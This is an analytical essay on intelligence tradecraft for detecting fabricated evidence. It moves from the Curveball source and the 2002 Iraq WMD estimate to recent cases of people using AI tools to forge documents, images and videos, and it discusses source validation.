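# Intelligence tradecraft as a check on evidence forged or altered with AI

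## How intelligence agencies use evidence and how evidence can be false

Intelligence agencies gather information that other people want to keep hidden, decide how far to believe it, and turn it into judgments for presidents, ministers and military commanders. Some of it comes from people, usually through an officer who handles them; this is human intelligence, or HUMINT. The rest comes from intercepted signals, satellite images, documents and records of what a country buys. Much of this information is incomplete or second-hand, and some comes from people who want to mislead, so the agencies have developed methods, which they call tradecraft, for testing sources, papers and their own reasoning. These methods are older than software that can imitate a voice or a letterhead, and they now have to work against evidence forged or altered with it.

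The US assessment of Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war is an unusually well-documented failure of tradecraft. In October 2002 the US agencies jointly told their government that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States invaded in March 2003, and the weapons were not there. Two official inquiries later reviewed the evidence piece by piece. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence produced its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), and the Silberman-Robb Commission, which President Bush appointed, produced its *Case Study* (2005).

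### From source to policymaker

A report begins with a person who knows something, or claims to. An officer of a collecting agency questions that person, or a liaison service (a foreign service that shares its reports) does so and passes on the answers. The collector writes up the answers and sends them to analysts, who compare them with the other information they hold and write assessments. On the most important questions, the agencies write a joint judgment called a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), which goes to the president, the cabinet and Congress.

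An Iraqi asylum seeker in Germany, code-named Curveball, made up a claim that Iraq was producing germ weapons in mobile plants and told it to the German foreign intelligence service. *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007) recounts that the Germans shared the claim in spring 2000 with the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which passed it to the CIA. CIA analysts thought it plausible and used it in the 2002 estimate. Secretary of State Colin Powell presented it to the United Nations Security Council on 5 February 2003.

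Collectors and analysts check sources in different ways. Collectors should confirm who the source is and that he has the access he claims, test his record and motives, and make sure that no hostile service controls him. Analysts rarely meet the source, so they can ask only whether the story is consistent, whether it is technically possible, and whether someone in the source's position could know it. According to the Silberman-Robb Commission, an analyst's validation can go no further than this, and a careful liar can pass all three tests. Dividing the work also allows each side to assume that the other has validated the source. Officials of DIA's human intelligence service told the commission that they had regarded themselves as a "conduit" for Curveball's reports and had left validation to the analysts. Both inquiries called that a failure of tradecraft.

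Assessments are checked less thoroughly at higher levels. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that the manager who approves an assessment often has not read the raw reports behind it. A senior analyst's work also tends to be edited without the review a newcomer's work would get. If no other agency takes part, one analyst's opinion can reach the president before any equally expert colleague has read it.

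The procedure for an NIE corrects some of this. A national intelligence officer, a senior specialist who manages the draft, first sets out the questions. Someone writes the draft, each agency's experts comment on it, and their representatives meet to debate their differences. An agency that still disagrees can record its dissent in a footnote. The draft then normally goes to peers within the agencies and to a panel of experts before the agency heads approve it. These steps test the reasoning, but they do not include questioning the source again.

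Policymakers receive intelligence last and have the least information for judging it. Powell's team spent days at CIA headquarters going through the draft speech item by item, trying to remove anything doubtful. CIA officers had serious doubts about Curveball by then, but the commission found no evidence that the agency's leaders told Powell about them.

Written rules now cover most of these steps. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) publishes *Intelligence Community Directives*, a list for all US intelligence agencies that includes separate directives on human intelligence, documents and media, sourcing, analytic standards and AI. ODNI is reviewing its policies.

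### The October 2002 estimate and what investigators found

Senators began asking for an estimate on Iraq on 9 September 2002, because Congress was about to debate the use of force. The first draft circulated on 23 September, analysts from the agencies met for a single day on the 25th, and the agency heads approved the text on 1 October. Estimates typically take three to six months. To save time, the National Intelligence Council, which produces them, skipped the peer review and the outside panel. Its vice chairman told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that outsiders would only have been "an amen chorus". He may have been right, but because experts widely shared the assumptions, their agreement would have been weak evidence that the assumptions were sound.

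The declassified key judgments of *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), as the agencies titled the estimate, cover three kinds of weapon:

- **Nuclear.** Most agencies held, with moderate confidence, that Iraq had restarted its programme around December 1998 and would probably have a weapon between 2007 and 2009. Their main exhibit was a purchase of aluminium tubes. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from the whole judgment, and the Energy Department from the reading of the tubes.
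- **Chemical.** The agencies had high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical agents. They wrote that it was again producing mustard, sarin, cyclosarin and VX, and that it probably held between 100 and 500 metric tons, much of it less than a year old. In the same sentence they admitted to having little specific information about the stockpile.
- **Biological.** They judged that research, production and weaponisation were all active and mostly larger than before the 1991 Gulf War, and that Iraq had mobile plants for making the agents.

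After the invasion, the secretary of defense and the director of central intelligence commissioned the Iraq Survey Group to find out what weapons had existed. It worked from May 2003 to September 2004, according to *The Iraq Survey Group and the Search for WMD* by Duelfer, the director's special adviser on the subject. The group's key findings, which open with *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004), contradict the estimate on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Saddam Hussein ended the nuclear programme in 1991, and investigators found no evidence of a concerted effort to restart it. Iraq destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons stockpile the same year, and there were no credible signs of later production. It appears to have destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992, and it gave up the programme in late 1995. The group found no mobile germ-weapon plants. Troops had captured two trailers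 in 2003 that the CIA announced were probably such plants, but they were almost certainly built to make hydrogen.

The group's evidence had gaps because its investigators could not search every munitions store and many of the detainees they interviewed feared prosecution. The group concluded that Saddam wanted to rebuild his weapons once UN sanctions ended. The estimate was right that Iraq had missiles with ranges beyond the UN limit of 150 kilometres, but none of this makes its main judgments correct.

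False evidence explains only part of the failure, because the agencies also claimed more than the evidence would have shown had it been true. The Senate committee's staff tried to set aside everything learned after the war and read the reports as analysts had in 2002. The committee still concluded that most of the major judgments were either overstated or unsupported by the underlying reporting.

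### Five ways evidence misleads

The phrase "fake evidence" covers five different faults, and a test that exposes one can be useless against another.

*Invented testimony* is an account of things the speaker did not see or that did not happen. It leaves no physical object to examine. Besides Curveball, at least three of the human sources behind the estimate gave testimony of this kind. Two had links to the Iraqi National Congress, an exile opposition group. The third, a chemist who had defected, said that Iraq had made tons of VX nerve agent in mobile laboratories and had built a combined nuclear, biological and chemical weapon. Analysts recognised that the combined weapon was absurd, but they rejected only the parts of his account they found incredible and kept the rest, including a claim that Iraq had learned to stabilise VX.

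A *forged item* is a document, recording or image that someone has made to look like the work of another person or office. The Iraq example is a set of papers forged to look like records of a uranium sale by Niger.

An *altered item* is a genuine item that someone has changed, for example by adding a truck to a satellite photograph or cutting a sentence from a recording. None of the main Iraq exhibits is an altered item.

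Evidence with a *false origin or date* is unaltered but mislabeled. For example, a real photograph of a weapons plant taken in 1990 becomes false evidence when someone captions it 2002, and examining the image for tampering will not reveal the false date. The closest Iraqi case involves testimony from a source with supposedly good access, who reported in July 2002 that Iraq had been making chemical agents in 1998. Analysts did not know that he had got this information from other, unidentified people.

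The last class is the *genuine item whose content is untrue or misread*. An honest person can pass on a falsehood, as one liaison source apparently did when he repeated what highly placed contacts in Baghdad had told him about chemical stocks. A reader can also draw the wrong conclusion from an item that is both authentic and accurate. The estimate's chemical judgment went wrong mainly in this second way. Satellite photographs showed a distinctive type of tanker truck at Iraqi ammunition depots. Iraq had used such trucks for chemical shipments in the 1980s, so analysts inferred that chemical munitions were on the move. From the number of shipments they inferred that the army already held chemical weapons, and from that, that production must have restarted within the past year. Both later inferences depended on the first. After the war, imagery analysts reexamined one of the sites with the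 strongest indicators and concluded that the activity there had been ordinary maintenance and supply. Even the apparent surge in traffic from March 2002 may have been partly an illusion, because US satellites began photographing many more of these sites that month.

The table sorts the main exhibits. The facts come mostly from the Silberman-Robb Commission; the sorting is an inference from them.

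| Exhibit | What it seemed to show | Class | Could examining the item for forgery have exposed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curveball's statements | Mobile biological plants | Invented testimony | No |
| Two sources with links to the Iraqi National Congress | Mobile plants; a new nuclear facility | Invented testimony | No |
| The defector chemist | Advances in VX | Invented testimony | No |
| The Niger papers | A uranium purchase | Forged item | Yes |
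| Source with unidentified sub-sources | Chemical production in 1998 | Closest to false origin | No |
| Liaison source with contacts in Baghdad | Chemical and biological stocks | Genuine, content untrue | No |
| Photographs of tanker trucks | Renewed chemical production | Genuine, misread | No |
| Aluminium tubes | Uranium enrichment | Genuine, misread | No |
| Order for US mapping software | Plans to attack the US with drones | Genuine, misread | No |

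Only one row has a yes, and that exhibit mattered little to the estimate's conclusions. The uranium claim appears in the body of the estimate but not among the reasons the key judgments give for a nuclear revival, and the State Department's bureau had already called the African uranium stories "highly dubious". Perfect forgery detection would therefore have left all three main judgments unchanged. Better vetting of sources would have weakened the biological judgment, because nearly all the reporting on mobile plants came from Curveball. It would also have weakened the chemical judgment, since a CIA analyst told the commission that much of the confidence about chemical weapons rested on the confidence about biological ones. The nuclear judgment would have survived because it depended on real tubes that Iraq was trying to buy.

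### Grading the source and grading the report

An honest person can be wrong and a liar can be right, so many services grade the person and the report separately. Source reliability is how far one can trust a source in general, given record, access and motive. Information credibility is how likely a particular report is to be true, whoever supplied it. British naval intelligence devised the usual scale in the Second World War, and NATO later adopted it. These are its grades, as *Admiralty Scale* gives them:

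| Letter | Source reliability | Number | Information credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

A report marked B3 comes from a source who is usually right, but the report itself may or may not be true. F means that the source has no record to go on, and 6 means that there is nothing to compare the report with, so neither is the lowest rating on its scale.

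A reliable source can give a false report. Suppose the CIA had recruited an Iraqi general whose information on troop movements had been accurate for ten years, which would earn him at least a B for reliability. In 2002 his handler asks about chemical weapons, and he sincerely answers that the army has a plan to use them if the Americans approach Baghdad. After the war, Iraqi commanders and senior defence officials told investigators they were sure such a plan existed, though they knew nothing about it themselves. The investigators found no sign that it ever had. Saddam had told only a handful of people about the decision to destroy the weapons, and he kept up the bluff to deter Iran. Checks on the general's identity, access and honesty would have found nothing wrong, because he deserved his grade even though his report was false.

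Conversely, distrust of the defector chemist was no reason to discard everything he said. One foreign service that had questioned him judged his information about the years before 1991 credible, but not his later information.

The number is also flawed because it depends partly on how well a report fits what the agency already believes. Under an older NATO standard, information was rated 5 if it contradicted earlier reports or a target's established pattern of behaviour. By that rule, a truthful report in 2002 that Iraq had destroyed its weapons would probably have scored badly, and Curveball's story would probably have scored well.

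In practice, people also fail to keep the two grades separate. Baker and colleagues found in 1968 that raters mostly chose matching pairs such as A1, B2 or C3, as though the letter determined the number. When Samet had US Army captains interpret the codes in two different tasks in 1975, about a third of their answers were ambiguous or inconsistent between tasks. *HUMINT* (2026), a survey of new technology in the field, still lists confusing source reliability with information credibility among the problems agencies have as they face deepfakes and synthetic identities. The 2002 estimate contains a damaging example. Its drafters described Curveball as a defector whom the agencies deemed "credible", apparently meaning that his account was technically plausible. An untrained reader would have taken it to mean that he could be trusted.

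## What AI changes for people who forge evidence

Deceiving an intelligence service has never required AI. Curveball made his false claims verbally, and the Niger papers were forged two decades before ChatGPT. But AI does make parts of the work easier, and a criminal case in Israel provides an unusually detailed public account of which parts.

### Invented intelligence for an Iranian handler

Israeli prosecutors charged two brothers with selling information, much of it invented, to an Iranian agent, in an indictment that was under a publication ban until a court lifted it in March 2026. The prosecutors had yet to prove their account at trial, but the defence does not dispute that the brothers sold invented information. The Jerusalem Post quotes the main defendant's lawyer as saying that they "sold fabricated information to the Iranians using ChatGPT" and deserved a state prize for it.

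According to the indictment, the main defendant and the agent began talking on Telegram in August 2025. The defendant gave a false name and offered to connect the agent with a soldier in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. He played the soldier himself, using the name of a real man whose identity card he had found online. To make it look as if the soldier was being persuaded, he staged a chat between two profiles he controlled and sent the agent screenshots. As the exchange went on, the agent raised his offer from a few thousand shekels to about 10,000, according to Ynet's *Two brothers charged with spying for Iran*.

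The agent did ask for the soldier's identity card, but received a video of another Israeli's driving licence. Unsatisfied, he demanded a photograph of the soldier holding a document, then settled for one of the soldier making an "okay" sign, which the defendant generated with AI. He asked for proof of service and got a document that the defendant had found online and edited. When he later asked about the unit, the defendant got answers from ChatGPT and sent them as a password-protected PDF.

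The intelligence took little effort to put together. The agent asked whether Israel had caused the helicopter crash that killed President Ebrahim Raisi of Iran in 2024. The defendant said yes, had ChatGPT produce a document to prove it, and photographed the result on a computer screen as though he were leaking a file. He took coordinates in Iran from Google Maps and passed them off as sites that Unit 8200 had mapped. He also mixed in some real information, including part of a conversation he had overheard between a military acquaintance and a senior official. The brothers earned more than 100,000 shekels.

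The defendant also found an Iranian man's personal details on Telegram and used Grok, another chatbot, to write a story in which Israel had recruited the man to help assassinate senior officials. Iran arrested and interrogated the man, then cleared him. Hidabroot's *Indictment* adds that the handler then told the brothers he felt deceived. The handler's earlier checks had all run through Telegram, where the defendant could fabricate whatever the handler requested. The interrogation reached someone the defendant did not control, but it put an innocent man through arrest and questioning.

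### The parts of a forger's work

A forger who wants a government to act on false evidence has up to six tasks. The last column estimates how much current AI reduces the work each one takes. These estimates are inferences from recent cases, because measurements of the work involved are not available for those cases.

| Task | What it takes without AI | Saving with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible content | Knowledge of the subject, or a gift for invention | Large, if the reader has no inside knowledge |
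| Correct style and format | Fluent language and a specimen to copy | Large, if specimens are public |
| Supporting images or audio | Editing skill, or a staged scene | Very large |
| Consistency across many items | Careful record-keeping, often by several people | Moderate |
| Answers to follow-up questions | Preparation and quick wits | Large in writing, small face to face |
| Delivery through a believable person | Someone with a real name, job and face | Large online, small in person |

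Content is easy to fabricate when the reader has no secret information to compare it with. The brothers' list of targets included an airport in Tehran, an official's residence and a factory. A chatbot with no access to Unit 8200 can offer only what a well-read outsider would guess, but that was enough for a handler who was also an outsider. Written questions also suited the defendant because they gave him time to consult ChatGPT before replying, whereas in person he would have had to know the answers.

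Poor language used to give foreign forgers away. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to create fake journalists and place anti-American stories (Langmoen, *How Iranian Operatives Used AI To Publish Fake Stories In US Media*). The company said AI had given the operators fluency and editorial ability, as well as scale and efficiency, The Jerusalem Post reported. Forgers can also copy official forms if they have a specimen. *Counter-OSINT and Its Implications for India's Security Strategy* (Ray Goswami, 2026) reports that North Korean spies have used generative AI to forge military identity cards for use against South Korea. A form that only insiders have seen is harder to copy, but also harder for an outsider to check.

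AI has changed the forging of pictures most. *The evolving role of AI-generated media in shaping disinformation campaigns*, from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), traces the change through fake profile photographs. From 2019 a forger could take a random synthetic face from a website but could not choose its appearance, and it often had misshapen glasses and a garbled background. By 2025 image models could draw a chosen person in a chosen place and fix or remove the glasses on request. The "okay" photograph was made to order in this way. It showed a particular invented man making a particular gesture, and it was sent in the middle of a conversation.

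AI helps less with keeping many items consistent, and forgers who reuse its output leave clues. DFRLab found variations of the same invented men on different accounts in a network that Meta and OpenAI attributed to STOIC, an Israeli marketing firm. The network had probably used Midjourney, which produces pictures in sets of four, so three look-alikes may mean there is a fourth account that nobody has found. According to Peck (2026), in *Pentagon wants to use AI-generated ‘personalities’ for decoy cellphones*, the US Defense Department is seeking much better fakes, made by software that can mimic real people on decoy phones well enough to fool an enemy's AI. Such a phone would presumably need calls, messages and movements that agree with one another for weeks. The department has asked for proposals, which suggests that it cannot yet buy such software ready-made.

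Someone also has to deliver the evidence, and AI can supply that person online, as it did for Iran's journalists, but plain impersonation also works. The Online Citizen's *OpenAI reveals Chinese influence operation targeting dissidents through ChatGPT data* (2026) reports that Chinese operators posed as US immigration officials to intimidate a dissident living in the United States, and used forged US county court documents to try to get dissidents' social media accounts removed. OpenAI discovered the campaign because a Chinese law enforcement official had been using ChatGPT to document it, so the case is better evidence of what a state forges than of how AI helps.

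### Mulligan's lone fabricators

Thomas Mulligan, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, served in the CIA from 2008 to 2014, partly as a case officer (someone who recruits and handles agents). In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* in March 2026, he warned that AI makes fabrications easier to produce and harder to detect. He has two kinds of fabricator in mind.

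One such forger is an agent whom a service already employs. He may start inventing reports because he has lost his access, fears dismissal, wants more money or has begun working for the other side. He knows his colleagues' names, the structure of his office and what he reported last year. A language model given all this can write new reports that fit the old ones. Using a public chatbot would be risky in a country that watches its citizens, so Mulligan expects a careful agent to install a model on his own machine and train it further there. The agent could also add notes on his case officer's personality and usual questions. A reliability grade of B from his years of honest reporting would then make the invented reports more believable.

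The other is a newcomer. Many people work for a ministry or another organization of interest, hold a title that suggests access, and would like a second income. In the past, few of them had the intelligence and storytelling skill to invent a persona, keep it supplied with false reports, and get through vetting. A language model can write the backstory and keep producing reports for as long as someone pays.

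Mulligan also argues that, until now, fabricators struggled to produce convincing photographs, videos and documents, and that those who managed it were double agents backed by an intelligence service. This is too strong for written reports, since private "paper mills" sold invented intelligence in the early Cold War without a state behind them, but it is more plausible for photographs and recordings. If he is right, a polished fake has also become a poorer clue to its maker, because it may now come from one person with a laptop rather than a hostile service.

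Mulligan says only that agents "may already" be doing this, and he describes his article as advice rather than a report on current operations. The Israeli case supports his argument about newcomers and suggests that he set the entry requirements too high. The main defendant did not claim to serve in Unit 8200. He said that he was about to enlist and that his access came through a friend, whom he had invented. Mulligan gives no example of an established agent who turned to AI, though a service that caught one would have good reason to keep it secret.

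He is more hopeful about human sources in general. If an adversary made ten deepfake telephone calls a day for every real call of intelligence value, interception alone could become useless or worse, but an agent who knew which calls took place could pick out the real ones. This works only if the service has good reason to trust the agent, and the fabricators described in the same article make that trust harder to establish.

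### What AI does not supply

A forger can imitate a bank's certificate much more easily than he can change the bank's own records. In 2025 a 27-year-old man in Busan, South Korea, allegedly took about 320 million won ($220,000) from investors with AI-made images of a medical licence and of cryptocurrency holdings. After the authorities caught him, he promised to repay the money and produced a certificate of his bank balance. The court dismissed the arrest warrant, apparently before anyone had asked the bank about the certificate. According to Jung's *Man accused of fraud arrested*, prosecutors returned to the case a month later and found that he had repaid nothing. They noticed that he had also forged a medical examination certificate, and they began to doubt the bank papers. The Asia Business Daily's *Posed as a doctor to defraud investors of 320 million won* reports that they then checked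 the bank's online record of the certificates it had issued, which showed that this one was fake. They also traced the account, which held 23 won, less than two US cents.

Forgers also make mistakes about details they do not know. During the US-Israeli war against Iran in March 2026, the *Tehran Times*, a state-aligned daily, posted satellite pictures of a US radar in Qatar before and after its supposed destruction. Researchers found that the second picture was an AI-altered Google Earth image of a US base in Bahrain. A row of cars stood in the same positions as in the authentic photograph from the year before (Taipei Times, 2026), but the fake still drew millions of views. AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* reports that the "after" picture also contained buildings missing from the "before" one, and that Google's detection tool found the company's watermark in it. According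 to an Al Jazeera report that AAP cites, missiles had hit the base in Qatar, so the forger had invented damage to illustrate a real attack.

Another image supposedly showed a damaged US base in Kuwait. Full Fact's *Fake photo of damaged US base in Kuwait shared online* concluded that AI had probably generated the whole scene, because the layout did not match real maps. An account impersonating the satellite-imagery firm MizarVision posted a picture of Qatar's Ras Laffan refinery. The layout of the oil tanks was real, but DW noticed that all the plumes of smoke were at nearly the same stage. Someone had cloned one plume, which can be done without AI.

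These fakes reached the public. An intelligence agency with its own satellites would hardly have needed to study parked cars to detect them, but everyone else has to find a genuine picture for comparison. The Decoder's *AI generated war footage is going viral* describes how gaps in real satellite imagery during the same war helped fakes spread.

A video is no longer good proof that someone was in a particular place at a particular time. Independent analysts map the front line in Ukraine from footage that they can match to a location. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a US think tank, reports in *Russia is integrating AI models into its cognitive warfare campaign against Ukraine* that Russian soldiers have exploited this since at least September 2025 by slipping into contested areas and raising a flag for the camera. That method put soldiers in danger because they had to go there.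 Russian sources now also use AI to insert soldiers with flags into real footage of places that no soldier has reached. ISW counted at least 35 suspected videos of this kind between June and August 2026.

The mapping project GeoConfirmed found what it called the first such case, in which someone had added a soldier with a flag to footage from a reconnaissance drone. The Insider's *OSINT analysts say Russian military used AI to fake territorial gains* traces the video to a Telegram channel with more than 75,000 subscribers, which presented it as proof that Russia had captured the settlement of Bilyi Kolodiaz. According to UNN's *Russian propaganda uses AI to create fake videos of "flag-raisings"*, Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation, a government body, says that propagandists have since moved from single clips to series that combine AI-made material with footage from real raids.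 The real footage can make the AI-made material look genuine.

Location data can also be falsified. Ray Goswami notes that both sides in Ukraine falsify satellite-navigation signals, and that false signals affected many flights at Delhi's airport in late 2025. Jamming and spoofing equipment does this without generative AI, but it weakens a record that investigators have used to check other evidence.

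All of these forgeries are known because somebody caught them, so we can learn a good deal from them about how forgers fail but almost nothing about how often they fail.

### Admiral Bradley's warning

In August 2026 Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, told a conference in Honolulu that hostile actors with simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information. Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* reports the speech. Bradley worried that military and civilian leaders who doubt what they see would struggle to unite against an attack. The same doubt would help anyone who wanted to dismiss true evidence as fake.

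His own example was that his staff had used AI for pranks, and he thought people outside the inner circle probably could not have told the difference. That is first-hand testimony about the quality of deepfakes, but it is not a case in which one misled a commander. A US military official, whom Defense One does not name, went further and predicted that AI would undermine confidence in all intelligence gathering. The Israeli handler's experience supports the narrower conclusion that a forger can defeat checks made entirely through a screen.

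Bradley also said that attacks by AI agents on government data were "coming" and that the United States was working to protect its systems. This prediction matters more for tradecraft than the pranks do. The Busan prosecutors succeeded because the suspect could forge a certificate but had not altered the bank's log. An AI agent that could break into such a log and change it would let a forger fake both the document and the record used to check it. None of the forgers in the cases above is known to have altered such a record.

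### Could states always forge this well?

States forged evidence long before AI, which is a reason to think that little has changed. Ray Goswami recalls a British unit that planted disinformation in the American press during the Second World War, and another that spread anti-communist propaganda, some of it false, from 1948 to 1977. In 2022, before ChatGPT existed, a Russian operative tried to infiltrate the International Criminal Court under the name Viktor Muller Ferreira, with an online past that his handlers had prepared. AI has not removed the need for staff either. The Chinese campaign against dissidents still involved hundreds of people and thousands of fake accounts, according to CyberScoop.

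Old methods also still work. Russian soldiers in occupied Luhansk staged the capture of the Ukrainian town of Borova, and their false report reached the General Staff, whose chief, Valery Gerasimov, announced that the town had fallen. Analysts then matched the footage to its true location, Euromaidan Press reports. People who can't forge documents themselves can also buy them. Intelligence Online's *Le boom des faux documents chinois devient un problème d'espionnage* (2026) describes a Chinese market in false documents that has outgrown small-scale production and alarmed the security agencies.

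AI has probably done little to improve the best state forgeries. It has done more to increase the number of forgeries, as the flag videos suggest, and most to help forgers without state backing. A competent intelligence service could have invented the soldier from Unit 8200 in any decade, but two brothers in their twenties would have found it much harder to produce the photograph and the answers on demand without AI.

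Small-time forgers can also create serious risks. In April 2026 Israel charged a 19-year-old who had allegedly sold an Iranian agent a forged plan for a joint US-Israeli attack. A 21-year-old allegedly helped him, and they apparently didn't use AI. Prosecutors argued that false information about Israel's readiness for war could have led Iran to launch a surprise attack, according to The Times of Israel's *Two young men charged with spying for Iran*. Prosecutors who want to keep suspects in custody have reason to stress the danger, but it is plausible that such information could prompt an attack.

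More amateur forgers would also make any given volunteer less likely to be genuine, even if state forgeries didn't change. Mulligan writes that most people who walk in with an offer of secrets are already fabricators, plants or otherwise of no use. In an invented example, a service hears from 100 volunteers a year, of whom 10 are genuine and 90 are fabricators. It accepts 80 percent of the genuine volunteers and 5 percent of the fabricators, which gives 8 true sources and an average of 4.5 false ones, so 64 percent of those it accepts are genuine. If AI doubles the number of fabricators, that share falls to 47 percent. If AI also doubles each fabricator's chance of being accepted, it falls to 31 percent. To return to 64 percent, the service would have to accept only one fabricator in 40, down from the original one in 20, without turning away more genuine volunteers.

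## Source validation and the Curveball case

If AI brings an intelligence service more fabricators, the service has to get better at telling them apart from genuine sources. Source validation is the name for that work. It asks four questions about a person:

1. Who is he? An officer compares his name and life story with records he did not supply, and asks people who ought to know him.
2. Could he know this? A suitable job title is not enough, because he must also have been in the right place on the right dates.
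3. Why is he talking? Honest sources also want money, asylum or revenge, so a motive alone proves little. A story that improves whenever the reward does is more worrying.
4. Does someone else control him? A hostile service may have sent him, or an exile group may have told him what to say.

None of these questions is about whether his story is plausible. A story is plausible if it could be true given what the listener already knows, so a well-read stranger can tell a plausible one about a factory he has never seen. Validation requires someone who can check records, talk to people and, if possible, meet the source.

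Validating a source who belongs to a liaison service is harder but not impossible. According to the Silberman-Robb Commission's *Case Study*, the CIA's operations directorate, which runs its human sources, routinely tries to assess even people it cannot meet. The agency responsible for Curveball did not try to assess him.

### Almost a hundred reports

Curveball was a chemical engineer. Between January 2000 and September 2001 the Defense HUMINT Service, the DIA's human intelligence arm, circulated almost 100 reports of what he had told the Germans. He claimed that Iraq had several mobile plants for making germ weapons, and that one had started production as early as 1997. He also claimed to have worked on the programme and to have been present in 1998 when an accident at a production site killed 12 workers.

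The Germans would not let the Americans question Curveball, saying that he would refuse to speak to Americans and knew no English. The Defense HUMINT Service, which saw itself as only a conduit, accepted this. Its officials held that a source was validated if analysts found the source's information credible.

The office still held this view after Powell's speech. On 11 February 2003, CIA operations officers wrote to the office that they were concerned that nobody had vetted Curveball. The division chief who received the message told a subordinate that he was "shocked" by the suggestion that the source might be unreliable. The subordinate replied that the CIA was "up to their old tricks" and accidentally copied the CIA on the reply.

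Meanwhile, the assessments that relied on Curveball became more confident. In December 2000 an intelligence report stated that "credible reporting from a single source" suggested Iraq had produced biological agents, but cautioned that the agencies could not confirm this. In October 2001 the CIA's weapons analysts judged that Iraq was still producing at least three agents. By September 2002 George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, was telling senators "we know" that Iraq had developed mobile production. Three other sources had each supplied only one report about mobile plants, and no American had yet established that Curveball could have known what he reported.

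### Warnings from 2000 to 2002

In May 2000 a Defense Department officer on loan to the CIA met Curveball once, to test whether he had been exposed to a germ agent or vaccinated against one. Either result would have supported his story about the accident. This was a good test because it did not depend on his word, but it was inconclusive. The officer noticed that Curveball spoke excellent English, contrary to what the Germans had told the Americans, and that he had a terrible hangover, although he had known about the appointment.

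*Case Study* recounts further warnings. In early 2001 the German service reported that Curveball was "out of control" and that it could not find him. In April 2002 another foreign service that received his reports told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of what he said because of the technical detail. But it had found inconsistencies, and it thought parts of his behaviour were typical of people it would normally consider fabricators. Around the end of September 2002 a CIA division chief asked a representative of the German service over lunch for access to Curveball. The representative answered that Curveball was "crazy", that meeting him would be a waste of time, and that he might be a fabricator. He added that his service would deny all this if asked officially.

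Some of these warnings were weak evidence. The strength of a piece of evidence can be measured by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing it if a hypothesis is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. A frightened exile who is telling the truth may drink about as much as one who is lying. If so, Curveball's hangover has a likelihood ratio close to one and should barely change anyone's view of whether he was lying. The commission noted that the early signs pointed more to instability than to dishonesty.

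The satellite images were much stronger evidence. In 2001 two foreign services pointed out that a six-foot wall blocked the path that Curveball's trailers supposedly took at Djerf al-Naddaf. Such a wall was very unlikely to be there if his account was true, but unremarkable if he had invented the trailers. The analysts "set that information aside" because they could not reconcile it with the rest of his account, which seemed plausible. They also speculated that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to deceive US satellites.

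That was possible, since Iraq had deceived inspectors before. But a temporary wall would have to come down when the trailers moved, so analysts could have tested the idea by looking for images without the wall. Instead, they used Iraqi deception to explain anything that did not fit. A CIA memorandum applied the same reasoning to the mobile plants as a whole, stating that years of fruitless searches by UN inspectors "indicate they are well hidden". Analysts who reason this way cannot discover that a source is wrong, because they treat even the failure to find a factory as support for his account.

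Some of the people who might have objected did not have the facts. CIA operations officers passed their messages about Curveball's behaviour to the agency's own weapons analysts but not to analysts at other agencies. The October estimate did not mention the handling problems, and CIA officers were still arguing about Curveball when Powell spoke.

### The exposure

Investigators could check Curveball's access only after the invasion. A team of analysts went to Iraq in early summer 2003 and looked for the people he had named as colleagues. Those people all denied knowing anything about a mobile weapons project, and the supposed designers did not know who he was. He had said that his office began the secret programme in 1995, but his former supervisors, friends and relatives told the analysts that the office had fired him that year. A relative said that he had spent long periods outside Iraq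 between 1995 and 1999, and his family said that he was abroad when the 1998 accident supposedly happened.

By the end of October 2003, the analysts who had done this work believed that Curveball's reporting was "all false". Others at the CIA were not convinced until January 2004, when the agency obtained travel records confirming that he had been out of the country. In March 2004 the CIA was finally able to interview him and asked about the wall, which he could not or would not explain. The CIA concluded that he had invented his reports, probably to gain permanent asylum, and recalled them in May. It found no evidence that the Iraqi National Congress or anyone else had directed him.

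Curveball would therefore have done well on two of the four questions, because he was a real Iraqi engineer and apparently nobody controlled him. A service that checked only for impostors and double agents would have passed him. But he failed on access, and there had been earlier signs of his motive. A CIA officer wrote in December 2002 that Curveball had been more forthcoming when he needed help with resettlement than after he had received it.

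Letting Curveball confirm his own story was also a mistake. When shown photographs of the two captured hydrogen trailers, he said some parts resembled those on the mobile plants he had described.

US officers could not have interviewed his old supervisors in Baghdad before the war, but if the Germans had allowed it, they could have asked him about the wall and tried to establish where he had been in 1998. The commission concluded that intelligence leaders should have pushed harder for access, even if that significantly harmed relations with the German service. That conclusion seems right given how much depended on him. In the autumn of 2002, the division chief who had heard the warning at lunch thought it was "no big deal" because he assumed that the agencies had other good sources on the mobile plants.

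### Why analysts believed him

The analysts had some reason to believe Curveball. In early 2000 they researched older reporting and found nothing "obviously wrong" with his account. It made sense that Iraq would move its production into vehicles to evade inspectors. A December 2002 memorandum, quoted in *Case Study*, lists more reasons for believing him. The table combines both sets of reasons. Its last column is an untested judgment about present language models.

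| Reason for belief | What it actually supported | Can a language model supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| The account was detailed and technical | The speaker understood the equipment | Yes |
| US contractors reproduced the design, and it worked | Such a plant was possible | Probably, with some technical skill on the user's part |
| Iraq had a reason to hide production in vehicles | The story made sense | Yes, from public history |
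| UN inspectors had found Iraqi documents about "mobile fermentation" | Iraqis had discussed the idea | Yes, if accounts of the documents are public |
| Buildings stood where he placed them | He knew the locations | Yes, if he gives it maps or satellite images |
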